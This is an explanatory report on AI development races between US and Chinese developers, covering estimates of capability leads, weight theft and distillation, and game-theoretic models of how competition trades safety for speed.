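# Security investment and multilateral agreements as levers on AI development races

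## What is an AI development race, and what could a rival steal?

An AI development race is a competition among companies, and among the states that host them, to build the most capable AI systems first. Testing a model, training it to behave as intended and protecting it from theft all take time and staff, so a developer that fears falling behind has a reason to spend less on them. The head of Anthropic, a leading US developer, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that a commercial "race to the bottom" can worsen the risks of AI, including misuse for cyberattacks and the loss of human control over AI systems. Amodei proposes pacing, which means holding capabilities back far enough for safety work to keep up, instead of racing ahead at full speed.

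### Who is racing, and how far apart they are

AI development involves two overlapping races. One is among US companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The other is between those companies and their Chinese rivals, which include large technology firms such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and startups such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. Governments take part in the second race through subsidies, export controls and encouragement; the White House titled its AI plan "Winning the Race". In either race, the developer or state ahead in capability is the leader, the one behind is the follower, and the distance between them is the lead. People usually state a lead in months, because it is roughly how long the leader could delay its work before the follower caught up.

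Among the US companies, the lead is small and changes hands often. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines many benchmarks into a single index, which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led on 27 October 2026 with 58 points, one more than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon then took first place with 60 and lost it within weeks to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65. By 17 November OpenAI was second again with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The order also depends on the models' settings, and the blogger thezvi noted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the top companies tie at 62 if Fable 5.2 runs one notch below maximum effort.

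Anthropic postponed training its next model that month by at least six weeks, mainly to better protect its weights and improve the model's alignment. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

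The lead over China is longer, but estimates of it vary widely. The research group Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. But when Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Kimi K3 ranked third in the world that month. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth because US companies had released newer models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). A lead is shortest just after the follower releases a model, which is also when the press writes about it.

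The estimated gap depends as much on the choice of tests as on the date. DeepSeek's own figures for its V4 model implied a gap of about two months, while the US government's testing centre, CAISI, put it at about eight after running its own evaluations, some of them on non-public questions. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its index so that 60% of it rests on private tests or hidden answers, and the gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download, as with most leading Chinese models) grew from 3 points to 12. Developers can tune a model to public tests, and public questions end up in training data, so the longer estimates are probably more reliable. Epoch AI, though, puts the average lag of open-weight models since January 2026 at only four months.

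All these figures compare released models, and US companies often keep their best models in-house for months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the US lead to account for this. The evidence suggests a US lead of six to nine months in late 2026, and the lead may be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* attributes China's recent loss of ground partly to new US limits on renting advanced chips abroad.

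### What a rival could take

Model weights are the numbers that encode what a trained AI model has learned. Most of the cost of developing a model goes into finding these numbers, but they are stored in files, and anyone who obtains a copy can run the model.

Because anyone can download open-weight models, they give a good idea of what a rival would gain by stealing a model's weights. The weights of Kimi K3 come to about 1.56 terabytes, which would fit on one ordinary hard drive. For running the model, Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites a configuration with 64 or more AI accelerators, which are specialised chips. That requirement would stop a lone hacker from making much use of a stolen frontier model, but a state or a large company with its own data centre could use the model immediately, query it without limit and retrain it to drop its safeguards.

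Stolen weights become outdated quickly, however. The thief gets the leader's current model but not the next one, and Kimi K3's fall from third to ninth place in about two months shows how fast a fixed model loses ground. To build a successor, the thief needs chips, data and people who understand how to train at that scale. Chips are the scarcest of these for China. The nonprofit 80,000 Hours estimates that the US has roughly 16 times China's computing power for AI and produces about 50 times as much. Stealing weights could therefore erase a lead overnight, but the leader could pull ahead again. This argument is weakened by Amodei's report that AI systems now do much of the work of building their successors, because a stolen model that can do AI research would supply some of the expertise the thief lacked, though it would still have to run its experiments on the thief's chips.

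Algorithmic insights are the techniques and know-how that developers use to build better models. In the RAND study *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) stress that these insights are spread across source code, documents, messages and people's heads, rather than held in one digital object. Some can be picked up from a brief conversation or a glance at a screen. An insight doesn't give a rival a finished system to run, but it helps the rival get more out of its own chips, both for its next model and for later ones. For a follower with few chips and good engineers, an insight may be worth more than a copy of a recent model's weights.

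Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The follower sends a stronger model many questions, records the answers (and the reasoning, where it is visible) and trains its own model to imitate them. This copies some of the stronger model's abilities without taking its weights, so protecting the weights doesn't prevent it. US companies and security agencies accuse Chinese developers of distilling American models on a very large scale.

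The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, has estimated how much distillation shortens the US lead, and ChinaTalk and 80,000 Hours both build on its figures. Based on how capability has grown with computing power in the past, the United States' 16-fold advantage in computing power should alone give it a lead of about 13 months. The lead that testers observe is about half as long, and the institute attributes the difference of some 6.5 months to distillation. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so if each doubling is worth the same amount of time, it is worth a little over three months. Distillation therefore helps the Chinese companies as much as two doublings, or four times as many chips. The evidence for this estimate is thin, as ChinaTalk acknowledges, and other ways of following, such as reading published research or buying training data once it has become cheap, may account for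 some of the effect. But if the estimate is even roughly right, the follower already depends heavily on the leader's work without stealing any weights.

### The race as a game

Game theory can model such a contest as a game with players, choices and payoffs, which are numbers for how good each outcome is for each player. Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose once between pacing and racing, without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs below are invented for illustration, and each cell lists A's payoff first.

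| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| A races | 8, 0 | 3, 3 |

If both developers pace, both have time to make their systems safe, and each gets 6. If both race, they split the market and face a greater danger, and each gets 3. If only one races, it takes the prize of 8 and the other gets nothing.

If B paces, A gets 6 by pacing and 8 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pacing and 3 by racing. Racing is better for A in both cases, so it is A's dominant choice. The same holds for B, so both race and get 3 each. This outcome is an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice, because a developer that switched to pacing alone would fall from 3 to 0. In this game, a prisoner's dilemma, mutual pacing would give each developer 6, but it is not an equilibrium because either could then get 8 by switching to racing.

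The payoff for racing alone might fall from 8 to 4, with the other payoffs unchanged, if both developers came to believe that a system built in a hurry would endanger even the winner.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 6, 6 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 3, 3 |

If B races, A still does better by racing (3 rather than 0), but if B paces, A now does better by pacing (6 rather than 4). A therefore no longer has a dominant choice. Mutual racing is still an equilibrium, but mutual pacing is now one too. This game is called a trust dilemma or stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post, but each could leave and catch a hare alone.

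A's best choice depends on how likely it thinks B is to pace. Call that probability *p*. Pacing gives A an average payoff of 6*p*, and racing gives it 4*p* + 3(1 − *p*), or 3 + *p*. Pacing is better when 6*p* is greater than 3 + *p*, which means *p* is above 0.6. A developer that thinks its rival is 50% likely to pace will therefore race, even though it would much rather they both paced.

Researchers disagree over which of these games is closer to the real contest, which has more than two players, unequal positions and many rounds. Still, we can use the tables to define what it would mean for a policy to change the race.

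A policy can change the payoffs. Cutting the 8 to 4 created a new equilibrium. Smaller changes can help too. If a developer that paces while its rival races gets 1 instead of 0 in the second table, both equilibria remain, but the trust that pacing requires falls from 60% to 50%.

A policy can also change what the players know. Each player acts on its beliefs about the payoffs and the size of the lead, and those beliefs can be badly wrong. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough and got no clear answer. Qian argues that fear of losing makes Americans see China as closer than the benchmarks show. A government with that fear may race even when its rival would have paced.

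A policy can also change which equilibrium the players expect, without changing payoffs or facts. In the trust dilemma, a promise may be enough, because a developer that believes its rival will pace does best by pacing too. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same promise by itself gives A no reason to pace, because the more firmly A believes it, the surer A can be of getting a payoff of 8 by racing.

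Two levers could affect a race. The first is security, which makes model weights and insights harder to steal. This can reduce what a developer loses by going slowly while its rival races, but it can also increase the gain from winning alone. The second is agreement between developers or between states, ranging from a shared security standard (a common minimum of protection) to a slowdown with inspections. Agreements can penalize racing, let each side check on the other, and give both a reason to expect restraint.

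## Why do developers race when all of them fear the result?

The tables above give each developer only two choices, but real developers decide how much safety to give up, and their decision depends on how far ahead or behind they are. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modeled several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI and asked how careful the winner would be. Most later models of AI races build on theirs.

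### How much safety a lead can buy

Each team in the model has a capability *c*, which stands for its talent, money and other resources. It chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − *s*.

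A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much worse it finds a rival's safe victory than its own. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *D*. Safety lowers a team's score as much as an equal amount of capability raises it, so if *D* is 1, the leader could take every precaution and still tie with a follower that took none.

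If the leader chooses a safety level *s*, the follower can let it win. This is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to the follower, because the leader's AI is safe with probability *s*. The follower can also overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *D*. That is worth about *s* − *D*, the probability that its own AI is safe. The follower therefore holds back as long as

*s* − *D* ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*.

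The leader wants to win as safely as it can, so it picks the highest safety level that doesn't tempt the follower to overtake. This level is *s* = *D*/*e*, capped at 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader can sustain a safety level of only 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. If it raised its safety level to 0.3, the follower would overtake it with a safety level just below 0.1. If enmity falls to 0.5 and the lead stays the same, the leader can sustain a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. At an enmity of 0.2, the leader can be completely safe.

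The case with an enmity of 0.5 shows why teams can race even though all of them fear the result. If both took every precaution, the leader would win and get a payoff of 1, and the follower would get 0.5. When they race, they get 0.4 and 0.2. But if the leader took every precaution, the follower could overtake it by choosing a safety level just below 0.8, which would raise the follower's payoff from 0.5 to about 0.8. The leader knows this and cuts its own safety in advance.

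Safety depends on the lead divided by enmity, so a lead twice as long adds no safety if enmity is also twice as high. The United States leads China by more months than US companies lead one another. But the US government would probably mind a Chinese victory far more than Google would mind an Anthropic victory, so the longer lead may not make anyone more careful.

Rivals can reduce enmity without liking each other more if they make winning less valuable. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models this by adding a promise from every developer to donate part of its winnings. Suppose enmity starts at 1, each developer pledges half its winnings, and each values donated money at 60% of money it keeps. The paper's formula then gives an effective enmity of 0.625, and a leader with a lead of 0.2 can raise its safety from 0.2 to 0.32. However, the winner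 might become powerful enough to break its promise.

### More rivals, and more knowledge of them

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when each team's capability is random, between 0 and a maximum *µ*. A high *µ* means skill matters more than cutting corners. The table applies their formulas to an enmity of 1 and a *µ* of 2.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
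|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, partly because the top two are then likely to be closer together. But if teams know only their own capability and *µ* is high, extra teams can reduce the risk, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to beat many rivals. Lowering enmity reduces the risk whenever there is any. Halving enmity cuts the 42% in the table to 23%.

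Knowing more about capabilities makes the race more dangerous because teams can tell when cutting corners would be worth the risk. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, so the winner is reckless only if all the teams are weak. When capabilities are public, the leader takes risks whenever the second team is close behind. Both situations become rarer as *µ* rises, but the chance that all the teams are weak falls much faster.

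This result depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. In its model of two states, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*m* × gap)), where the gap is its lead in score and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. With a gap of 0.2, the leader wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1, 77% if *m* is 6 and 98% if *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the leader's safety level approaches *D*/*e* again.

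Higher decisiveness usually makes a race more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then adds more to the chance of winning. It also changes how information about capabilities affects the danger. When states learn each other's capabilities, they may compete less if they find they are far apart, or both cut safety if they find they are close. In simulations with an enmity of 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities was safer than private knowledge when *m* was below about 6, and more dangerous above that.

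Learning about a rival's progress can calm a race or intensify it, and the Cold War offers examples of both. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the belief. The United States built missiles in a hurry, and when it learned the truth in 1961 it had 40 to the Soviets' four. Openness might have calmed that race. The launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957 intensified competition by showing the US government that a rival it had underestimated was slightly ahead. President Eisenhower then gave the American satellite programme a higher priority.

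These cases illustrate the argument but hardly test it. Khrushchev was bluffing, so the Americans had false information rather than no information, and they responded by building more missiles, which is different from building missiles less safely.

The atomic bomb is a better example of changing decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists still published important results. By 1942, the US and British governments were confident they could build a bomb soon. The US then increased its spending enormously, and later went ahead with the first test even though some project scientists still worried it might ignite the atmosphere.

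The top AI companies have swapped places within weeks, and no lead has yet ended the race, which suggests that small leads have not been decisive so far. If so, public rankings may do more good than harm, especially where they show that a follower is far behind. That could change if AI systems speed up AI research so much that a lead of a few weeks decides the race. Close rivals would then learn from the same rankings exactly when to cut corners.

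Both models so far count only the winner's precautions, but the loser's AI could also cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues also counted the loser's precautions, the risk rose because each state got less of the benefit of its own caution and so had less reason to be careful.

There is some evidence that people behave as these models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simplified race chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and players also responded to their opponent's last move. The participants were not running AI companies, but the result suggests that falling behind can make people reckless even if they are not especially drawn to risk.

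Companies also have limited staff and computing power, and whatever they use for speed they can't use for safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms dividing their resources this way while racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the mental work people do. In the model, splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts those resources from safety towards speed, which makes AGI more dangerous if someone reaches it.

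They also found a market size above which firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Firms do this because staying out wouldn't stop the others or protect them from the others' disasters. Consolidation helps in some conditions, which agrees with Armstrong and colleagues' advice to encourage teams to merge.

Developers also have reasons to hurry besides rivalry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) distinguishes the contest for the prize from impatience for the benefits and from the fact that much of the danger falls on others. An agreement between rivals could make the contest less intense without making developers more patient.

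### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

In Armstrong's model, someone always builds the AI, so the teams choose only how carefully to build it. If rivals could also agree to go slowly, or not to build it at all, their reasons to keep the agreement would depend on whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma.

Many people in AI policy think the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that an arms control agreement would be extremely unstable, because a state that fell months behind might never catch up. The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes this argument to dispute it.

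*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND, 2025) presents a model that can produce either game, despite its title. Two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. The country that reaches AGI first gets a benefit *A*, and the other gets a smaller benefit *B*. If both choose the same pace, they are equally likely to come first. If only one accelerates, the slower country comes first with probability *x*, which is less than 0.5. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger.

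If the other country keeps to the normal pace, accelerating raises a country's chance of coming first by 0.5 − *x*. This gain is worth *g* = (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). Accelerating also brings the loss *c*, so it is worthwhile only if *g* is greater than *c*. If the other country is already accelerating, both countries will bear *c* anyway, so accelerating in reply gains *g* with no further loss and is always worthwhile.

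The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma if *g* is greater than *c*, and a trust dilemma if *c* is greater than *g*. For example, if *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.25, then *g* is 2. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma if *c* is 1 and a trust dilemma if *c* is 3.

In the trust dilemma, a country does better by holding back if the probability that the other country will hold back is above *g*/*c*. With a gain of 2 and a cost of 3, that threshold is 67%. Raising the cost to 10 lowers it to 20%. Greater danger therefore makes an agreement possible and reduces the trust it requires.

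This explanation depends largely on the assumption that one accelerating country is enough to create the full risk of disaster. If a second country's acceleration added to that risk, the second country would have less reason to join in. Abraham and colleagues list this among the changes that could alter their results.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental work) is a trust dilemma. They start from what supporters of racing already believe, which is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about their own survival. If this is true, they argue, even the winner faces three serious dangers:

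- Nuclear-armed rivals would see the project as a threat to their existence and might go to war to stop it.
- A system able to defeat any army would be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it. Loss of control would also be more likely, because a decisive advantage probably requires a very sudden jump in capability.
- The few people in charge of the system could overpower their own country's democratic institutions.

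A state that raced alone would therefore do much worse than if both sides had held back. Someone who expects a smaller military advantage can reject much of this argument, but also has less reason to fear losing. The argument is least likely to persuade people who expect a decisive advantage and are confident that their own side could control the system.

Katzke and Futerman also show how a state could accept the danger and still race. Suppose the US thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which the US considers as bad as losing control. The US will then build it, because that is the smaller risk. It would hold back only if it believed China was less than 10% likely to go ahead.

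Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, start with a prisoner's dilemma and lower two of its payoffs. They first lower the payoff when both sides race, because a race increases several risks, including nuclear war and loss of control. They then lower the payoff for racing alone, because the winner may not get a decisive advantage. If capability grows gradually, a small lead may not be enough to dominate a rival, and a very large lead is hard to build.

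The table compares these payoffs, and the trust they require, with the RAND example.

| Payoffs to one player | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues, *c* = 1 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 3 | No amount is enough |
| Abraham and colleagues, *c* = 3 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 67% |
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 11% |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, at the start | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | No amount is enough |
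| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, revised | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 100% |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revised payoffs support their conclusion less than they suggest. They write that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but under their payoffs it is still at least as good as holding back whatever the rival does, and better if there is any chance that the rival will race. They warn that only the order of the numbers matters, but this problem comes from the order.

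The paper's own reasoning allows a stronger result. Its payoffs include the danger of a hurried system only when both sides race, although such a system would also be dangerous if only one side raced. Subtracting another point for this danger would reduce the payoff for racing alone from 3 to 2, which would make the game a trust dilemma that requires 50% trust.

They also argue that a country's decision to race makes its rival more likely to race, an effect that models can capture if players move repeatedly, but not if they each choose once, at the same time.

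### How bad a disaster has to be

In Armstrong's model, a disaster is never worse than a rival's victory at full enmity. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops this limit. It sets the value of a safe victory at 1 and lets the harm from losing control of superintelligence, *C*, be any multiple of that. A state can pause, which in the paper's formulas means taking complete precautions, or race, which makes it faster but carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins.

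Suppose the two states are level, the loser gets nothing and luck plays only a small part. Their formulas then give these results:

- If *C* is below about 1.6, both states race.
- If *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9, the game is a trust dilemma.
- If *C* is above 8.9, each state pauses even if the other races.

Both thresholds fall if the loser gets more. If the loser gets 0.3, they drop to about 0.8 and 5.9. They also fall if luck plays a larger part, because a state then gains less by cutting corners.

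A lead can change the outcome. If one state is ahead by 0.2 and *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the follower races. The follower then wins about 38% of the time, so the leader's caution alone can't make the race safe.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates of *C* are rising, and point to expert warnings, opinion polls, safety summits and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. This evidence is weak, because governments give up very little by signing a declaration. Arbel and Tokson also note in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) that President Trump rescinded Biden's order as one of his first acts in office. They deny that the United States and China are in a race at all, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in 2025 that no race to AGI was under way yet.

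*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* offers a simpler test based on the probability of doom, meaning that the winner loses control of its AI. If neither side builds superintelligence, both get 0. A side that builds it alone either wins or causes doom. If doom is *k* times as bad as winning is good, building alone is worse than mutual restraint when the probability of doom is above 1/(1 + *k*), and the game is then a trust dilemma. For a leader who thinks doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%.

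According to the post, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more, so by their own estimates an agreement could be in their interest, depending on how much they value winning. One reader objected that a leader who hopes AI will defeat ageing might see rapid progress as a matter of life and death, which would make *k* much smaller.

This threshold doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose to a rival, so the post correctly concludes that fear of losing can't turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. But the fear does increase the trust a side needs before it should hold back. Suppose the probability of doom is 20% and *k* is 9. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a side should hold back when it is at least 44% confident that its rival will too. If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, it should be at least 62% confident. Aschenbrenner's worry about falling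 permanently behind is therefore a good reason to expect an agreement to be fragile, even if the race is a trust dilemma.

One confident developer is enough to make worried ones race. In most of these models, both sides have the same view of the danger, but real leaders disagree about it. Suppose two governments agree that *k* is 9, but one puts the probability of doom at 20% and the other at 5%. The first would hold back if it trusted its rival. The second's estimate is below the 10% threshold, so it will race whatever the first does, and the first will then race too. Emery-Xu and colleagues found something similar when they let states differ in how much they mind a disaster. A careful state chooses less safety against a careless rival than against another careful one.

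## When can rivals slow down without an agreement?

In most of the models above, each developer chooses once, without seeing what its rival does. Real developers choose again with every AI system they train, and they can watch each other's releases. A developer can slow down for as long as its rival does the same, and speed up if the rival does. Two rivals might therefore restrain each other without an agreement.

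In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) work out when this is enough to hold back two firms that care only about profit. They wrote it that September, soon after Amodei called for pacing.

### Pacing at a safety threshold

Each firm chooses its development speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and its capability is the total of its past progress. A safety threshold marks the level of capability that current safety research and institutions can handle. It rises at a steady rate *g*, between 0 and 1, and neither firm can make it rise faster. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. If the leader goes above it, both firms face a hazard, a yearly chance of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard can grow as the leader moves further above the threshold.

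A firm's profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's. Because α is greater than β, both firms earn more if they advance side by side. They discount future profits at rate *r* per year.

Suppose both firms are exactly at the threshold. If they pace together at speed *g*, their profits grow by *g*(α − β) a year and there is no danger. A profit that starts at 1 and grows steadily has a present value of 1 divided by the discount rate minus the growth rate. Pacing is therefore worth

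1 / (*r* − *g*(α − β)).

If both firms race, their profits grow by α − β a year, but a hazard of *h* lowers expected profits just as a higher discount rate would. Racing is worth

1 / (*r* + *h* − (α − β)).

Pacing is worth more if its denominator is smaller, which simplifies to

*h* > (1 − *g*)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the yearly growth that the firms give up by pacing. In a real race the hazard would probably keep rising, so Fudenberg and Koh use an effective hazard, the constant hazard under which racing would be worth the same as it is under the rising one.

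For example, let *g* be 0.5 and α − β be 0.06. Profits then grow by 6% a year if the firms race and 3% if they pace, so pacing is worth more when the effective hazard is above 3% a year. With a discount rate of 10%, pacing is worth 14.3 times current yearly profit. Racing is worth 16.7 times at a hazard of 2%, but only 12.5 times at a hazard of 4%.

A hazard of 3% a year adds up to about a 26% chance of disaster over ten years. Firms facing slightly less than that would still prefer to race, because in the model they consider only their own lost profits. They would be more willing to pace if they also considered the harm to everyone else.

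### Three levels of danger

Fudenberg and Koh also ask when each outcome is an equilibrium, and they find separate conditions for pacing and racing:

- Pacing is an equilibrium if the effective hazard is at least (1 − *g*)(α − β).
- Racing is an equilibrium if the effective hazard is at most (1 − *g*)α.

The cutoff for racing is higher, so both are possible within a range. The table continues the example, with α at 0.10 and β at 0.04.

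| Effective hazard | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below 3% a year | Only racing |
| 3% to 5% a year | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 5% a year | Only pacing |

Pacing is an equilibrium whenever both firms would do better pacing than racing, so the cutoff is the same as in the payoff comparison. If one firm speeds up, its rival sees this and races too, and the first firm gets only the value of a race. Unlike in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, it never gets the payoff from racing alone.

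The cutoff for racing comes from weighing the hazard a firm avoids by slowing down against the profit it loses. Suppose a firm is slightly ahead, at the threshold, and its rival will race whatever happens. If the firm slows to the threshold's speed for a year, it avoids a year of hazard, but its capability will be lower by 1 − *g* from then on. That costs it about (1 − *g*)α of its profit, or 5%. If its rival slowed down too, the firm would get back (1 − *g*)β, or 2%. Slowing down therefore costs the firm 5% of its profit if it slows alone and 3% if both slow. If the hazard is between those two figures, the race is a trust dilemma.

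A leader that slows down can lose little even if its rival never does. In one of the paper's examples from the middle range, the leader earns about 1.5% less than it would have by racing. In such a case, public statements might be enough to change expectations. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all voiced support for pacing after Amodei's essay. But if the firms' effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, such statements won't change what they do.

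Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy also requires the leader to give up its lead. The follower races until it has caught up, and the leader eventually stops so that it can. A firm might accept this to protect its profits, but a government that sees its lead as a matter of national security probably wouldn't.

Firms that are far above the threshold may not pace at all, because it would take too long to catch up with them. With a constant hazard of 4% and the other numbers above, two evenly matched firms would wait if the threshold would reach them within about two years, and race if it would take longer.

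Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, firms that pace can grow almost as fast as firms that race, so the cutoffs fall from 3% to 1.2% and from 5% to 2%.

### Hidden progress

Fudenberg and Koh also allow for the months in which firms keep new models in-house. They assume a new capability stays hidden for a fixed time and brings profit and danger only once the firm deploys it. A firm can therefore race in secret during that time. Its rival will race too once it finds out, but both will then be moving at full speed, so the first firm's lead never shrinks.

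How much this matters depends on how much a rival loses when the other side leads. The table uses the paper's formula with a hazard of 4%, a discount rate of 10% and a *g* of 0.5. The difference between α and β is always 0.06, so the loss from pacing together is the same in every row.

| α | β | Longest hidden lag at which firms still pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.04 | 9 years |
| 0.30 | 0.24 | 14 months |
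| 1.00 | 0.94 | 3.5 months |

In the last row, a year of full-speed progress by one firm nearly triples its profit and cuts its rival's by about 60%. In that case, pacing would fail if companies kept their best models in-house for four months. Above the upper cutoff, (1 − *g*)α, the lag doesn't matter, because the danger outweighs even the gain from racing alone.

Firms could therefore benefit from revealing their internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest doing this through outside evaluators who work inside the companies, such as staff from the testing organisation METR.

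This seems to conflict with Emery-Xu and colleagues' finding that public knowledge of capabilities can make a decisive race more dangerous. The results differ because states in Emery-Xu's model use that knowledge to decide how much safety to give up in a single contest, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can also use it to respond when a rival speeds up, which removes the rival's reason to do so.

No one wins their race permanently, either. A lead brings higher profits, but the follower stays in business and can catch up. Someone who expects the first superintelligence to give its owner permanent control would reject this assumption, and with it much of the case for restraint without an agreement.

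### When a follower gambles

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the follower can race without endangering anyone, because only the most capable system is dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), instead assumes that the danger depends on how well a state understands what it deploys.

In their model, two states gain knowledge by chance over time. In each period, a state can wait or deploy. Deploying the most powerful version it can build makes a state more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster, than deploying a weaker one. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy without risk, so waiting is worthwhile unless the rival gets there first. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −*e*, where *e* is enmity, and both get −1 if there is a disaster.

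A simple case shows when the follower gambles. Suppose it is sure to lose if it waits, which gives it −*e*. If it deploys now, there is a probability *q* that this settles the race, by victory or disaster, and a probability *d* of disaster. Otherwise it loses anyway. Deploying is therefore worth −*d* − (1 − *q*)*e*, and the follower gambles if

*e* × *q* > *d*.

If *d* is 11% and *q* is 50%, the follower gambles when enmity is above 0.22. If *q* is only 15%, the follower gambles only when enmity is above 0.73. The paper's full condition is more complicated, because a follower that waits may still catch up, but it also depends on the product of enmity and *q*.

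A hostile follower with a real chance of winning can be more dangerous than an equal rival, because if it caught up, it could deploy an equally powerful system and understand it better. When enmity is moderate or the follower is weak, the follower waits instead, and the danger rises as it catches up. In Armstrong's model, by contrast, a longer lead always allows at least as much safety as a shorter one.

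A US lead of six to nine months probably makes China more like a capable follower than a hopeless one. If so, lengthening the lead slightly could make China more reckless, and only a much longer lead would persuade it to give up. Stafford and colleagues warn against using the model to justify helping or hindering a particular state, and suggest that reducing enmity may work better.

They also show that safer technology can increase the total danger. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if the risk of doing so is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20%, the follower can hold back. Above 20%, the leader can hold back too, and the states deploy only a weaker version if they draw level. Research that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore remove both states' restraint.

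In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a lower hazard can likewise make disaster more likely. If the hazard above the threshold fell from 4% to 2.5% a year, firms that had been pacing safely would start to race, and the chance of disaster over ten years would rise from zero to about 22%. Safety research helps in their model when it raises the threshold faster, but it can backfire when it only makes crossing the threshold less deadly.

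### When the fear of disaster cancels out

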